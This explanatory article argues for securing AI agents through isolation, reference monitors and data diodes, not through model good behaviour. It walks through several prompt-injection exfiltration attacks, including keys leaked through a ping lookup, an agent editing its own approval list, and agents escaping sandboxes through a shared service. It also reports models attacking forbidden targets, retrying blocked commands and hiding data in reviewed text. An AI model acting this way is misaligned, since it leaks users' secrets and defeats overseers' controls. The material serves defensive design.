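# Safety by construction: air gaps, on-premises data and post-quantum cryptography as alternatives to trusting AI agents to behave well

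## What it means for security not to depend on an agent's conduct

Safety by construction is the practice of arranging machines, networks, data and keys so that a software agent cannot cause a given harm, whatever it tries to do. An agent here is an AI model that pursues a task by calling tools, running code or sending messages. Most efforts to make agents safe focus on the model itself. Developers train it to decline harmful requests and to ignore instructions that strangers plant in the material it reads. Safety by construction changes the model's surroundings instead. An owner may cut the machine off from every network, keep the data on hardware in the owner's building, or encrypt the data so that a stolen copy is useless. The ideas date from the early 1970s, when the concern was untrusted users of shared computers.

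### A planted instruction

Claude Code, a programming agent from the AI company Anthropic, reads and edits files and runs commands on a developer's computer. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026), a position paper from Google, the University of California San Diego and five other institutions, describes how an attacker could turn Claude Code against its user. The attacker hides a sentence in a code file. When the agent opens the file during ordinary work, it mistakes the sentence for an instruction and reads a settings file that holds the user's API keys, the passwords that programs use with online services. It then runs ping, a command that tests whether another computer responds. To contact a computer by name, ping first has to look up its address in the domain name system, the internet's directory. If the agent writes the stolen key into the name, the lookup sends the key to a server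 that the attacker runs.

Security researchers call the planted sentence a prompt injection and use the term "exfiltration" for the unauthorized removal of data. Claude Code asked for human approval before many commands that could send data to unknown places, but ping was on the list of commands that needed no approval.

One remedy is a better model that recognizes the planted sentence and ignores it. The keys are then safe only as long as the model does this in every file and for every wording an attacker tries. The other remedy is to run the agent on a machine with no outside connection. Even if the model follows the planted sentence, opens the key file and runs ping, the lookup can't leave the machine, so the keys don't leak.

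### Boundary, monitor and trusted base

*Agent Security is a Systems Problem* treats the model the way an operating system treats a program of unknown origin, making no assumptions about its behaviour. A security boundary separates the untrusted model from whatever needs protecting, and every request between them must cross it. An agent crosses this boundary when it accesses files, runs commands, uses the network or writes to lasting storage.

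The reference monitor sits at this line and checks every request. The idea goes back to *Computer Security Technology Planning Study* (Anderson, 1972), a report for the US Air Force, which wanted people with different security clearances to share one computer. Anderson's panel assumed a malicious user, someone with a legitimate account who writes programs to take over the operating system from inside. A barrier around the building does not stop such a person. The panel recommended a mechanism that compares each attempt to use a file, a program or a device with a table of permissions. The table lists users and programs down the side and files and devices along the top, with entries such as "read" or "write" where they meet. The mechanism must be tamper-proof, every request must go through it, and it must be small enough for people to analyse and test completely.

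These requirements are harder to meet than they sound. Anderson applied them to the HIS 635, a mainframe of the period, and its operating system, GCOS III. The hardware kept each user's program inside its own area of memory, which made it a reference monitor of sorts. But the operating system handled input and output for the program, mostly with the memory check switched off, so the check did not cover every request. Treating the operating system as the monitor did not work either, because it and its supporting software ran to between 200,000 and 300,000 instructions, far too many to test completely.

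The trusted computing base is the hardware, software and settings that must work correctly for the security claim to hold. Nibaldi (1979), in *Specification of a Trusted Computing Base (TCB)*, used the term for all the access control mechanisms of an operating system. For agents, *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* includes the host operating system, the sandbox (the restricted environment in which the agent runs), the reference monitor and the policy that it enforces. It excludes the model and, in general, the model's tools. The word "trusted" is slightly misleading, because it means only that the owner depends on a component, whether or not there is evidence that the component is reliable.

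Two more terms come from the eight design principles in Saltzer and Schroeder's *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (1975). Complete mediation means the system checks that every access to every object is authorized, including during start-up, recovery, shutdown and maintenance. Least privilege means every program and every user works with only the permissions the job needs. In the paper's airline example, a reservation agent may book and cancel seats for passengers he can name, but the airline may want to keep him from printing the whole passenger list. Claude Code had far more latitude. A coding task may not need the key file at all, and it seldom needs every command with every possible argument.

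Saltzer and Schroeder also advised designers to list what is permitted and refuse everything else. If an entry is missing from that list, a legitimate request fails and somebody complains, whereas a missing prohibition can go unnoticed for years. The advice is good, but it would not have protected the keys, because Claude Code already had a list of permitted commands and ping was wrongly on it.

### Confinement

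The problem of a program that needs to read private data and might pass it on is also older than AI agents. *A Note on the Confinement Problem* (Lampson, 1973) considers a customer who gives data to a service, a program written by somebody else. The service could harm the customer by doing its job badly or by leaking the data to its owner. Wrong results are at least visible, but the customer will generally have no sign of a leak. Confinement deals only with leaks. A confined program cannot transmit information to any program except its caller.

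Lampson gave a sufficient rule for this, total isolation, under which the confined program makes no calls on any other program. He called the rule "quite impractical" because even routine requests to the operating system can carry information. A service can write a file for its owner to collect later or encode data in the bill for its work. It can open and close a shared file in a pattern, so that another program can read one bit at a time by checking whether the file is locked. It can also vary how heavily it loads the machine, so that a program running alongside can recover the message from changes in speed. Lampson called this last kind of path a covert channel because nobody meant it to carry information.

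Lampson instead proposed a weaker rule, under which a confined program may call another program that is also confined or that the customer trusts not to leak. The customer must also trust the operating system, which closes the remaining channels, for instance by slowing a program down so that its timing carries no message. Where this is impractical, Lampson suggested limiting how much can leak.

*Agent Security is a Systems Problem* describes another attack, which is a modern counterpart to the bill. An attacker used text in an untrusted document or website to plant instructions in the long-term memory of the ChatGPT app for macOS. From then on, the app sent the user's conversations to the attacker by displaying an invisible image whose web address contained the user's data. To load the image, the app had to send a request to that address, and the request carried the data out.

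### Neighbouring terms

"Safety by construction" has no standard definition. The closest phrase in current use is "secure by construction". *Designing Agentic AI Systems with the ORCHIDEAS Framework* (Huang, 2026), an article on the Cloud Security Alliance's site, applies it to designs whose security properties are invariants of the architecture, meaning conditions that hold in every state the system can reach. In one example, a digital token lets an agent read customer record 12345 for sixty seconds and for one task. The agent cannot use that token to read record 67890, or to read record 12345 after the minute is up. Huang contrasts such designs with systems that depend on checks at run time. The contrast seems overdrawn, because something has to check the token at run time too, and the important difference is whether that check can be bypassed.

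"Secure by design" describes how people develop a product. Anderson argued early on that a system is unlikely to become secure by retrofit if its designers did not build security in from the start. A product can meet that standard and still rely on a model's refusals. Disconnecting even a badly written program from the network can make one particular harm impossible.

"Correct by construction" is a programmer's term for developing a program together with the evidence that it meets its specification. Anderson recommended such proof techniques to show that a secure system's model, design and implementation correspond. The techniques suit a small reference monitor, and engineers have since verified whole operating-system kernels. Engineers cannot apply them to the AI model because it has no specification precise enough for a proof.

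Model alignment means training a model so that its conduct matches what its developers and users intend. In *Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing*, Christodorescu, Fernandes and colleagues (2025) sort defences for agents into model-level work such as alignment, system-level isolation and mediation, and user-level measures such as approvals and audits. They want the levels to work together, but they worry about security claims that rely on the model as part of the trusted computing base. If a guard correctly refuses 99 per cent of the time, an attacker can exploit the remaining 1 per cent.

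A reference monitor permits or rejects each of an agent's actions before it takes place. This differs from monitoring in the usual sense, where people record the agent's actions and step in when something looks wrong, which may be after the data have left the system.

Zero trust is a rule about the grounds for granting access. According to Huang, components establish trust through cryptographic proof of identity, within limits set by policy, and never assume it from network location or past interactions. This stops impostors, but it does less against an agent that has proved its identity, is authorized to open a file, and then follows a planted instruction to send the file elsewhere.

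### The form of a security claim

Every claim of safety by construction has the form "if assumptions S hold, harm H cannot occur, whatever adversary A does."

The agent's conduct can enter this formula in two places. A system that relies on training puts it in S, so that the data are safe if the model refuses. Safety by construction puts it in A, and S may then contain nothing about what the model will choose to do. For the stolen keys the two versions look like this:

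| | Relying on refusal | No route out |
|---|---|---|
| H | The keys reach someone outside the machine | The same |
| A | Anyone who can write text that the agent reads | The same person, plus the agent itself doing anything its tools allow |
| S | The model ignores every planted instruction, or a person stops every command that could carry the keys | The machine has no network link, direct or through another machine; its hardware and operating system offer no substitute; nobody carries the agent's output outside unchecked |

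The last assumption is easy to miss. If the developer publishes code the agent wrote, that code may contain the keys. Still, an engineer can inspect everything in the right-hand list, and no inspection of a model gives comparable assurance about how it will respond to the next planted sentence.

Engineers can also examine a system and still misjudge it. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* recounts how OpenAI ran agents in separate sandboxes with restricted network access and some model-level safeguards disabled. The agents shared a service that supplied software packages. They found that it would make outside requests for them, and they also used it to pass messages between sandboxes. They then compromised the infrastructure of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and gained administrator access to an OpenAI research cluster. In the formula, S included the false assumption that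 the package service only delivered packages. *Basic Principles of Information Protection* had warned half a century earlier that every mechanism users share is a potential path for information between them.

The position paper concludes that such failures do not prove containment ineffective in principle. This is correct, but one can describe any escape afterwards as a failed assumption, so the claim is useful only where people can establish S before the agent starts work. Failed break-ins do not establish S because, as Anderson observed, the security of a system is still unknown when testers find no way in.

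The claim also covers only H. An agent on an isolated machine can still delete the keys or write bad code, just as Lampson's confined service can still do its job badly. Saltzer and Schroeder pointed out that preventing all unauthorized use is a negative requirement, which is hard to prove because it requires anticipating every threat. They feared that concentrating on mechanisms that are logically impossible to defeat would give designers false confidence in the whole system.

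### The argument in four premises

The argument for safety by construction has four premises and concludes that the owner of something valuable should base its security on the routes that lead to it, without relying on the agent to behave well.

1. Nobody can guarantee an agent's conduct. Training may make a harmful action rare on the inputs that developers have tried, but an attacker is free to choose others.
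2. The harm needs a route to something protected. To leak a file, an agent must be able to reach both the file and an outsider. A person who acts on the agent's output counts as part of a route.
3. People can remove that route, or have a part simpler than the agent check everything that passes along it. "Simpler" carries Anderson's meaning, small enough to analyse and test completely, which rules out a second language model as the checker.
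4. The system that remains is still useful. Lampson promised only that a confined program would not leak, and he granted that a program which works when free may not work under confinement.

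## Why good behaviour is not accepted as a guarantee

Nobody can guarantee an agent's conduct, although the evidence has shifted during 2026. Attackers who adapt to a defence have broken nearly every one that researchers tested in this way. The newest models resist planted instructions far better than their predecessors did a year earlier, but there is still no guarantee, mainly because an attacker who can try many times may eventually succeed.

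### The model as an untrusted part

*Agent Security is a Systems Problem* assumes an attacker who controls some of the web pages, documents, code or tool results that an agent reads. The attacker needs no access to the model's internals and has not compromised the trusted computing base. The paper assumes nothing about the model's behaviour, so its security argument must hold even if the model has learned to game its tests, carries a backdoor from its training, or is swapped for another model. If the reference monitor blocks a forbidden action before it runs, the paper counts no violation, whatever caused the request.

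The model is distrusted because it receives the user's instructions and a stranger's web page as a single stream of tokens, the word fragments that it processes. A conventional operating system can separate instructions from data by marking an area of memory as writable or executable but not both, so data arriving from outside cannot run as a program there. Developers have trained models to ignore instructions in passages labelled as data, but nothing enforces the labels.

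The paper conjectures that persistent attackers will always get round such training, but it lists as an open research question whether anyone can build a practical model that provably separates instructions from data.

### Eleven attacks on real products

The paper supports its position with eleven attacks that security researchers demonstrated on products such as Microsoft 365 Copilot, ChatGPT and the programming agent Devin. One targeted Amp, Sourcegraph's programming agent, which could edit the settings file that listed the commands it could run without approval. Following a planted instruction, Amp added an entry to the list, and the attacker's commands then ran on the developer's machine. Anderson's requirement that the monitor be tamper-proof would have ruled this out.

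A table in the paper lists the principles each attack broke. All eleven attacks broke secure information flow, the rule that sensitive data must not reach places the policy has not cleared. Six broke least privilege, three broke complete mediation, and two broke the tamper resistance of the trusted computing base. The table also marks two attacks under "human weak link", the principle that designers must allow for mistakes by users, administrators and developers.

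These counts are rough. The paper's text also lists a lack of least privilege as a cause of the ChatGPT memory attack, but the table omits it. The score of eleven out of eleven is less significant than it looks, because in one case the paper counts accepting instructions from an unknown source as a breach of information flow, and by that standard every successful prompt injection is such a breach. Ten of the eleven attacks also come from the blog of one researcher, J. Rehberger. The table is good evidence that familiar engineering failures explain real attacks, but it cannot show how often models comply with an attack.

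The attack on Cursor, an AI code editor, is the most relevant to how agents behave. An attacker planted instructions in a ticket in Jira, a program for tracking work, and Cursor leaked secrets from the developer's machine. The model had protections against this, but simple rewording got past them. The attack worked only if the developer had turned off confirmation prompts.

### Attackers who adapt

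Researchers often test a proposed defence on a fixed list of known attacks. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) tested twelve published defences against attacks adapted to each one. Their automated attacks repeatedly propose texts, score the target's responses and revise the most promising candidates. One version calculates useful changes from the model's internals, another trains an attacking model on the results of its earlier attempts, and a third uses a language model to rewrite the best candidates over many generations. The study also included a competition with more than 500 participants and $20,000 in prizes.

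The defences fell into four groups, and none held:

- Some add wording to the prompt. Spotlighting, for example, marks the trusted text and tells the model to pay extra attention to it. Known attacks succeeded in as few as 1 per cent of cases, while the adaptive search succeeded in more than 95 per cent.
- Others train the model on examples of attacks. For MetaSecAlign the rate rose from 2 to 96 per cent.
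- A separate detector can screen what goes into or comes out of the model. The search beat three of the four detectors in more than 90 per cent of cases and the fourth, PIGuard, in 71 per cent.
- The last group relies on something the attacker does not know. MELON runs the agent a second time with a harmless task and raises an alarm if it makes the same tool calls. The search succeeded in 76 per cent of cases without knowing the design, and in 95 per cent once it did.

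These percentages give the share of test cases in which the attacker eventually found a text that worked, which is much easier than succeeding on a single try. The attackers also had plenty of computing power, and the researchers ran the agent tests on a subset of 80 cases. On a selected set of cases, the automated search succeeded 69 per cent of the time, while the human participants together broke every one. Nasr and colleagues still recommend detectors as a limited layer that stops unsophisticated attackers.

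Many of the twelve defences were research prototypes, but attacks also succeed against commercial models. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports a competition on thirteen leading models. Participants wrote text for one source that the agent would read, such as an email or a code file. To succeed, the text had to make the agent do something harmful and, in nearly all scenarios, conceal it in the final reply to the user. The 464 participants made about 272,000 attempts, of which 8,648 succeeded.

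Attacks succeeded against every model, at rates ranging from 0.5 per cent of attempts for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5 per cent for Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. Even against Opus 4.5, participants found a working attack in 13 of 37 scenarios. They had the advantage of reading the conversation up to that point and knowing exactly which action to trigger, so Dziemian and colleagues treat the rates as an upper bound for attacks confined to one turn of conversation.

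### What the newer models achieve

The best evidence for relying on good behaviour comes from system cards, the test reports that laboratories publish with their models. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that Astra resisted instructions planted by OpenAI's own attacking model in 99.79 per cent of queries, up from 96.23 per cent for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. On a set of 1,810 attacks collected by the security firm Gray Swan, an attacker allowed 15 attempts per scenario succeeded against Astra in 8.5 per cent of cases.

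Anthropic's figures for Claude Opus 5 are lower still. Schneier on Security's *Anthropic’s Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (2026) quotes an attack success rate of 0.2 per cent for one attempt and 2.0 per cent within 15 attempts on Gray Swan's test. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports that no attack worked in any of 129 scenarios in a separate test of browser agents.

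The two laboratories' numbers are hard to compare because their tests seem to differ. Anthropic reports a failure rate of 20.0 per cent within 15 attempts for GPT-5.6 Sol, and OpenAI reports 27.0 per cent for the same model. The Gray Swan set consists of attacks that people had already written, many of them against weaker models. A low score on it shows resistance to known attacks, which is the kind of evidence that Nasr and colleagues found misleading.

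Results also depend heavily on what the agent is doing. VentureBeat reports that the older Claude Opus 4.6 withstood all 200 attempts in a restricted coding environment, but that a single attempt succeeded 17.8 per cent of the time when the model operated a graphical interface. For the later Opus 4.8, it reports that an adaptive attacker succeeded in 7.03 per cent of attempts in coding, or 2.09 per cent with extra safeguards. A perfect score for one model in one setting is therefore weak evidence of how the next model will perform.

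The laboratories themselves have been cautious. Anthropic's *Mitigating the risk of prompt injections in browser use*, published with Opus 4.5, called prompt injection "far from a solved problem". The Decoder reports that OpenAI conceded in December 2025 that the problem may never be fully solved. Opus 5 is a large improvement on the models of that time, but its attack success rate of 0.2 per cent is still above zero.

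### The arithmetic of repeated attempts

Suppose an agent fails with probability p at each attempt and the attempts are independent, so that the result of one does not affect the others. The chance of at least one failure in n attempts is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If an agent fails in 0.1 per cent of attacks, an attacker who makes 1,000 independent attempts has a 1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 63 per cent, chance of succeeding at least once. The chance reaches 50 per cent after 693 attempts. Reducing the failure rate to 0.01 per cent lowers the chance over 1,000 attempts to about 10 per cent, but an attacker who can make 10,000 attempts again has a chance of about 63 per cent.

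To keep the risk over 1,000 attempts below 1 per cent, the agent may fail only about once in 100,000 attempts. A tester who sees no failures in n independent trials can say with 95 per cent confidence only that the failure rate is below roughly 3/n, so demonstrating that rate would take about 300,000 trials without a failure. By the same rule, finding no successful attacks in 129 browser scenarios is compatible with attacks succeeding in up to 2.3 per cent of similar scenarios. These bounds apply only to attacks like the ones tested.

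Several of the published figures give success rates for both one attempt and many, which allows a rough check of how realistic it is to assume independence. The figures for Opus 4.5 come from The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals*.

| Model and test | One attempt | Attempts allowed | Prediction if independent | Measured |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 5, Gray Swan | 0.2% | 15 | 3.0% | 2.0% |
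| Opus 4.8, Gray Swan | 0.5% | 15 | 7.2% | 5.5% |
| Opus 4.5, Gray Swan's stronger attacks | 4.7% | 10 | 38% | 33.6% |
| Opus 4.5, Gray Swan's stronger attacks | 4.7% | 100 | 99% | 63% |
| Opus 4.6, graphical interface | 17.8% | 200 | Almost 100% | 78.6% |

The formula predicts too many successes every time, and by a wide margin once the attempts run into the hundreds. This is probably because scenarios differ in difficulty. If one scenario in a thousand always failed and the rest never did, the average failure rate would still be 0.1 per cent. But an attacker who made 1,000 attempts at one randomly chosen scenario would have only a 0.1 per cent chance of success, because repeating the attempt would not change the result.

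This is less reassuring for an owner whose agent meets 1,000 different scenarios, because the chance that at least one of them is weak is again 63 per cent. An attacker who knows which scenario is weak needs only one attempt.

It is fair to assume that an agent's failures are independent across many separate tasks if each has fresh material and a fresh start and nobody is learning from the results, but not if the attempts have something in common. Dziemian and colleagues reran attacks that had worked before and found that on the Claude and GPT models they worked again at least half the time. One template, which presented the conversation as a simulation with a fake control panel, succeeded in 21 scenarios and on nine models with minimal changes. Once somebody has found such a text, the average failure rate no longer gives the agent's chance of failing on the next attempt.

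Copies of a model also share its weaknesses. If 0.1 per cent of attacks succeed, 1,000 attacks produce one success on average, whether or not their outcomes are independent. But a shared weakness makes the successes cluster, so a company may see none for months and then lose data from hundreds of agents in a day.

None of these percentages is the chance of a breach in ordinary use, as TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* notes. Here n is the number of attacks, and most pages an agent reads contain none. But the owner doesn't control n, and an agent that handles thousands of outside messages a day gives an attacker many chances to raise it.

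### Manipulation, error and the model's own aims

An agent can go wrong even without prompt injection, by making a mistake or by pursuing something that neither its developers nor its users intended. The Astra system card contains evidence of both.

OpenAI placed Astra in simulated workplaces with ambiguous instructions, similar-looking resources and complicated permissions. The model also had a policy on when to ask the user for approval. OpenAI still classed the outcome as misaligned in 3.0 per cent of cases, which included unauthorized payments and data leaks. The rate for GPT-5.6 Sol was 8.0 per cent.

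After the Hugging Face break-in, OpenAI tested agents on extremely hard hacking exercises, with an easier but forbidden target planted in the surrounding test equipment. Sol, running without its production safeguards, mounted a substantial attack on the forbidden target in 55.4 per cent of runs, although nobody had planted an instruction to do so. Astra mounted no such attack in any run. OpenAI cautions that the test covers only two planted services and does not establish that Astra would respect every limit elsewhere.

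The designer of a security boundary doesn't have to settle whether Sol was pursuing an aim of its own or carrying out its assigned task too zealously. Suppose an agent asks to send a customer file to an outside address. It may be following an instruction planted by an attacker, it may have confused two recipients, or it may want the file outside for some purpose of its own. If the policy forbids sending customer files outside, the reference monitor refuses the request in every case. People need to know the cause only after the refusal, when they decide whether to retrain the model or find the attacker.

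A mistake by an agent gets past the boundary only by chance, whereas an outside attacker or a model with its own aim can search for a gap. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* therefore recommends that designers build boundaries that can withstand a deliberate search.

A boundary that works regardless of an agent's motives also cannot detect harm the agent does within its permissions. The designers of the Gray Swan competition chose harmful actions close to each agent's ordinary work. In one scenario, an agent checking a user's email marked a message about an important contract deadline as read and left it out of the summary. An email agent may well need permission to mark messages as read, and a monitor that allows this would have no basis for blocking it here.

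### What better conduct still contributes

Developers can fairly reply that a better-behaved model makes fewer harmful requests for the boundary to stop, and the position paper accepts this. The benefit is large when the boundary is imperfect. Suppose a monitor wrongly permits 1 per cent of harmful requests. An agent that makes 1,000 harmful requests will almost certainly get one through. If the agent instead makes a harmful request in only 0.1 per cent of 1,000 attacks, and the monitor's errors are unrelated to the agent's, the chance that any attack succeeds is about 1 per cent. The calculation fails if an attacker can choose text that both persuades the agent and directs it to a request the monitor wrongly permits.

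An agent's behaviour also matters after a command is blocked. OpenAI tested what its models do when an automatic reviewer blocks a command. Sol tried to get round the decision in 5 per cent of runs, mostly by retrying something similar, and Astra in none. Each retry is another chance to find a gap, so a flawed boundary lasts longer when the agent accepts the refusal. In the case of the contract email, the boundary has nothing to block, so the user's main protection is the model's resistance to the planted text.

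## Air gaps and one-way links

An air gap is the absence of any network connection between a system and outside networks. A reference monitor must check each request an agent sends outside, whereas an air gap leaves no connection for sending one. Owners can also choose weaker forms of isolation. Even an air gap lets data through when somebody carries a drive from one machine to another.

### What counts as an air gap

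The usual definition of an air gap, from Shirey's *Internet Security Glossary, Version 2* (2007), requires that two systems have no physical connection and that data moves between them only by hand. Read literally, the first condition allows a wireless link. Josefowitz's *Definition of "Air Gapped"* (2022), a message to a network security mailing list, quotes a proposal to close this loophole by adding the words "or wirelessly".

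The second condition lets data cross as long as a person moves it. The Australian Cyber Security Centre's *Fundamentals of Cross Domain Solutions* (2019), a guide to moving data between networks of different sensitivity, treats a drive passed between two systems as a temporary connection, so using one in effect bridges the gap.

*Securing Intelligence* (Viggh and Tsagaratos, 2026) uses "air-gapped" strictly for AI models on networks disconnected from the outside world, but many writers use the term more loosely. TechTarget extends it to "logical" separation by encryption and access rules inside one network. The Australian Cyber Security Centre defines an air gap as physical separation but later applies the term to systems separated only by software or encryption. Someone buying an "air-gapped" service should therefore ask whether any cable or radio link exists.

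### Degrees of isolation

The arrangements in this table run from the easiest to undo to the hardest.

| Arrangement | How it works | What an agent inside can still reach |
|---|---|---|
| Filtered connection | A firewall passes traffic that matches its rules | Every outside service the rules allow, and anything those services will contact for it |
| Segmented network | The owner divides the network into zones and restricts traffic between them | Everything in its own zone, and other zones through the permitted connections |
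| No outbound route | Routers and firewalls offer the machine no path outside | Other inside machines, including any that have a path of their own |
| One-way link | Hardware carries data in a single direction | Inside machines; also the outside recipient if the link points outward, but without a reply |
| No link | No cable or radio joins the system to the outside | Inside machines, and people who carry its output away |

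The order does not hold for every harm. A machine with an outward one-way link can leak more data than a machine with no outbound route, although an intruder will find it much harder to reverse the link than to add a route.

Software settings enforce the filter, the zones and the missing route. An administrator's mistake can change those settings, and so can an intruder with administrator rights. In 2026, the UK's National Cyber Security Centre and agencies from six other countries published *Secure connectivity principles for Operational Technology (OT)*, guidance for the computers that run machinery. It suggests hardware controls for high-risk sites, because no wrong setting can open a return path through a diode.

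Firewalls that examine the content of traffic as well as its address have to decrypt it first, so a compromised firewall exposes everything that passes through it. Zones limit an agent's reach but don't eliminate it. In one of the NCSC's examples, a sensor may communicate only with its own controller, but an agent that took over the sensor could still send the controller false readings. An agent on a machine without an outbound route can also use another system's route, as OpenAI's agents did through the shared package service.

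The NCSC advises operators of factories and power stations to open every connection from the inside, so that no port accepts connections from outside. This is meant to stop attackers outside the network, but an ordinary connection carries data both ways once it is open, so an agent inside could use it to send files and receive instructions.

### How a data diode works

An optical network link normally has a path for each direction, but a data diode has only one. A transmitter on the sending side converts data into pulses of light, and a detector at the other end of the fibre converts them back. The receiving side has no transmitter, and there is no return fibre (OT Security Notes, 2026). *Data Diode Security Target*, a certification document for one such product, describes two separate circuit boards with independent power supplies. The optical part on the sending board contains only a transmitter.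 Even an intruder who controls both computers cannot send data backwards through the diode, because the receiving end cannot produce light and the sending end cannot detect it.

Most internet software cannot work across such a link because it uses TCP, a protocol in which two machines must exchange messages before any data moves and the receiver then acknowledges what arrives. Across a diode, the first message gets no reply, so the connection never opens. UDP, a simpler protocol, can cross because it sends packets without waiting for replies.

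Makers work around this problem by putting a proxy server on each side of the diode, as NCC Group's *Sophisticated protection against sophisticated attacks* (2023) describes for its Fox DataDiode. The sending proxy accepts a file over ordinary TCP, supplies the acknowledgements itself and sends the data through the diode as a one-way stream. The receiving proxy collects the stream and opens a new connection to the destination. The sender gets no confirmation that the file arrived intact, so designers usually repeat data or add extra data that the receiver can use to repair losses.

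A proxy cannot supply an answer that exists only on the far side, so an agent cannot browse the web, log in to a distant machine or call an online tool through a diode. But the diode does not limit how much data it passes. The faster Fox DataDiode carries 10 gigabits per second, so a terabyte, enough for the weights of a model with a trillion parameters at one byte each, crosses in about 13 minutes.

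The trusted computing base varies between products. The part of it that enforces one-way flow can be as small as two optical parts and a strand of glass. However, OPSWAT (2024), the certification document for another diode, defines the evaluated part as software running on Linux machines at both ends. A buyer who wants a physical guarantee should check whether the certificate covers the optical hardware.

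### Inward and outward links

An inward diode protects secrecy because the link lets data into the isolated network but not out. Nexor's *Importing Patches to a Secure Network*, a vendor's account, describes a UK government agency that brings in software updates this way. The NCSC suggests the same arrangement for feeding activity logs into an isolated monitoring system.

An outward diode protects integrity, meaning that outsiders cannot use the link to alter the system or send it commands. A power station can send out its instrument readings without accepting any data in return. The US cybersecurity agency CISA recommended one-way links for control systems in September 2021, according to CSIAC, a research centre of the US Defense Department. Under the NCSC's plans for isolating a site during an attack, operators may keep the outward diodes running and cut every other connection, so they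 can still see what the machinery is doing.

A programming agent with access to a developer's keys can still read instructions planted in imported material if it sits behind an inward diode, but it cannot send the keys out through the diode. An outward diode stops anyone from planting instructions through the link, but an agent that goes wrong for some other reason can send the keys out at the link's full speed.

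Many owners install two diodes to carry traffic in both directions. The Australian Cyber Security Centre describes this as a common design, with separate filters on each path. New Zealand's signals intelligence agency, the GCSB, points out that separate paths make it much harder for an attacker to break in and extract data by the same route. The NCSC, however, calls two opposed diodes an "anti-pattern" when software on the trusted side processes untrusted content and coordinates the two flows. The advice is compatible, because two diodes joined by software that answers requests make a two-way connection whose safety depends on that software. RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (2026) combines diodes with strict partitioning and fixed software in its design for data centers that run AI models.

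### One update going in

Suppose a supplier fixes a flaw in the program that runs an AI model on an isolated machine. A careful owner would bring in the update like this:

1. **Build.** The supplier compiles the update on connected computers. The Australian Cyber Security Centre counts developers' mistakes and interference during manufacture or delivery among the threats to isolated networks.
2. **Sign.** The supplier computes a digest, a short number that changes if anyone alters the file, and signs it with a secret key. The signature shows who released the file and that it is unaltered, provided that quantum computers cannot forge that type of signature.
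3. **Scan.** The owner's staff check the file with antivirus software on a separate machine. They may also run it in a closed test environment and watch what it does.
4. **Carry.** They copy the file to a new drive or a write-once disc that holds nothing else and take it to the isolated network. An inward diode can replace the walk.
5. **Verify.** A machine inside recomputes the digest and checks the signature against the supplier's public key, which staff installed earlier. The check has to happen inside because an intruder on the scanning machine could alter the file after the scan. It should also reject old versions, whose signatures remain valid after their flaws become known.
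6. **Install.** An administrator tries the update on a spare machine and then installs it on the live one. The agent must have no rights over the installer or the stored key, or it could approve its own updates.
7. **Log.** Staff record the digest, the version, the drive and the people involved, in a place that the agent cannot alter.

Scanning is the weakest of these steps. For documents, the Australian Cyber Security Centre prefers to rebuild the file in a different format, which can destroy hidden code without anyone having to recognize it. This doesn't suit programs, because any change to the file invalidates the signature and may break the program. OPSWAT, which sells inspection tools, concedes that disk images, installers and firmware bundles are difficult or impossible to inspect with traditional tools. The owner relies mostly on the supplier to be honest and to keep its signing key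 safe, since a malicious update from the supplier would still have a valid signature.

The procedure also takes staff time, which is one reason isolated machines tend to run old software. Nexor, which sells an alternative to manual transfers, describes them as labour-intensive and prone to poor practice.

### One result coming out

Suppose the agent has read thousands of confidential maintenance records and the owner wants to send its summary outside. The agent can write the summary to a folder but has no permission to move it further. A small program checks the file against a schema, which lists the permitted fields and the values each may hold, and rejects anything that does not match. It also rejects any file whose sensitivity label does not allow release. Another program rebuilds the text in a plain format, which removes comments, hidden layers and details of how the file was made.

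Someone who knows the subject then reads what is left and approves it. Staff copy the approved file onto a fresh drive, or send it through an outward diode, and log what left and who approved it. Software also tracks the number and size of the files and stops the flow if either exceeds a limit.

Human review offers little protection against an agent that is trying to hide something. The Australian Cyber Security Centre warns that people are unreliable at finding hidden content without technical help, and that they get worse as the material gets longer or arrives more often. There are effectively unlimited ways to hide information in valid data. An agent could signal one bit by writing "large" instead of "big", and no reviewer would object to either word. The agency concludes that, for complex files, controls can slow a leak but are unlikely to stop it.

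Checks on output that lower the rate of leakage protect large secrets, such as model weights, far better than small ones, such as passwords. If each release is a form with ten yes-or-no answers, it carries at most ten bits, leaving aside its timing. Leaking a 256-bit key would take at least 26 forms, whereas a page or two of free prose might hide the whole key. A terabyte of model weights contains eight trillion bits, so an agent that hid 1,000 bits on every page would need eight billion pages to leak them.

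### How attackers have crossed the gap

Attackers have crossed air gaps for years, using USB drives in the known cases. *Mind The Gap* (2024) reports that the worm agent.btz infected a classified US military network. Stuxnet, which became public in 2010, entered the Iranian enrichment plant at Natanz on a USB device and destroyed centrifuges there, as Urgent Communications' *USB devices the common denominator in all attacks on air-gapped systems* recounts. It exploited a flaw in how Windows handled shortcut files that let its code run without anyone choosing to open it. Because the harm took place inside the plant, the attackers needed no route out, and a diode that blocked outward traffic would not have prevented it.

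The best survey, by the security company ESET (2021), compared all 17 publicly known sets of malware built to communicate across air gaps. They spanned about 15 years, and four became known in the first half of 2020. All of them attacked Windows and used USB drives to move data across the gap. More than three-quarters used malicious shortcut files or Windows' automatic start feature to enter the isolated network or spread within it.

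Most of the 17 worked through two infected computers. Malware on a connected machine copied itself onto a USB drive when someone plugged one in. When the same drive was used on the isolated network, the malware collected files and hid them on the drive. Once the drive was back in the connected machine, that machine sent the files to the attacker. In rarer cases there was no connected machine, and the evidence suggested an accomplice on site. About half of the 17 could only send information out, so the attacker could not send new commands after the infection.

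Schneier on Security's *Ramsay Malware* reports that Ramsay, discovered in 2020, gathered Word, PDF and ZIP files in a hidden folder, and that some versions attached copies of themselves to programs on removable drives. Attacks through removable drives still work. In October 2024 ESET reported that GoldenJackal, an espionage group, had used USB drives against European governments. According to TechRadar's *European government systems hit by air-gap malware attack*, the group stole data from isolated government systems at least three times.

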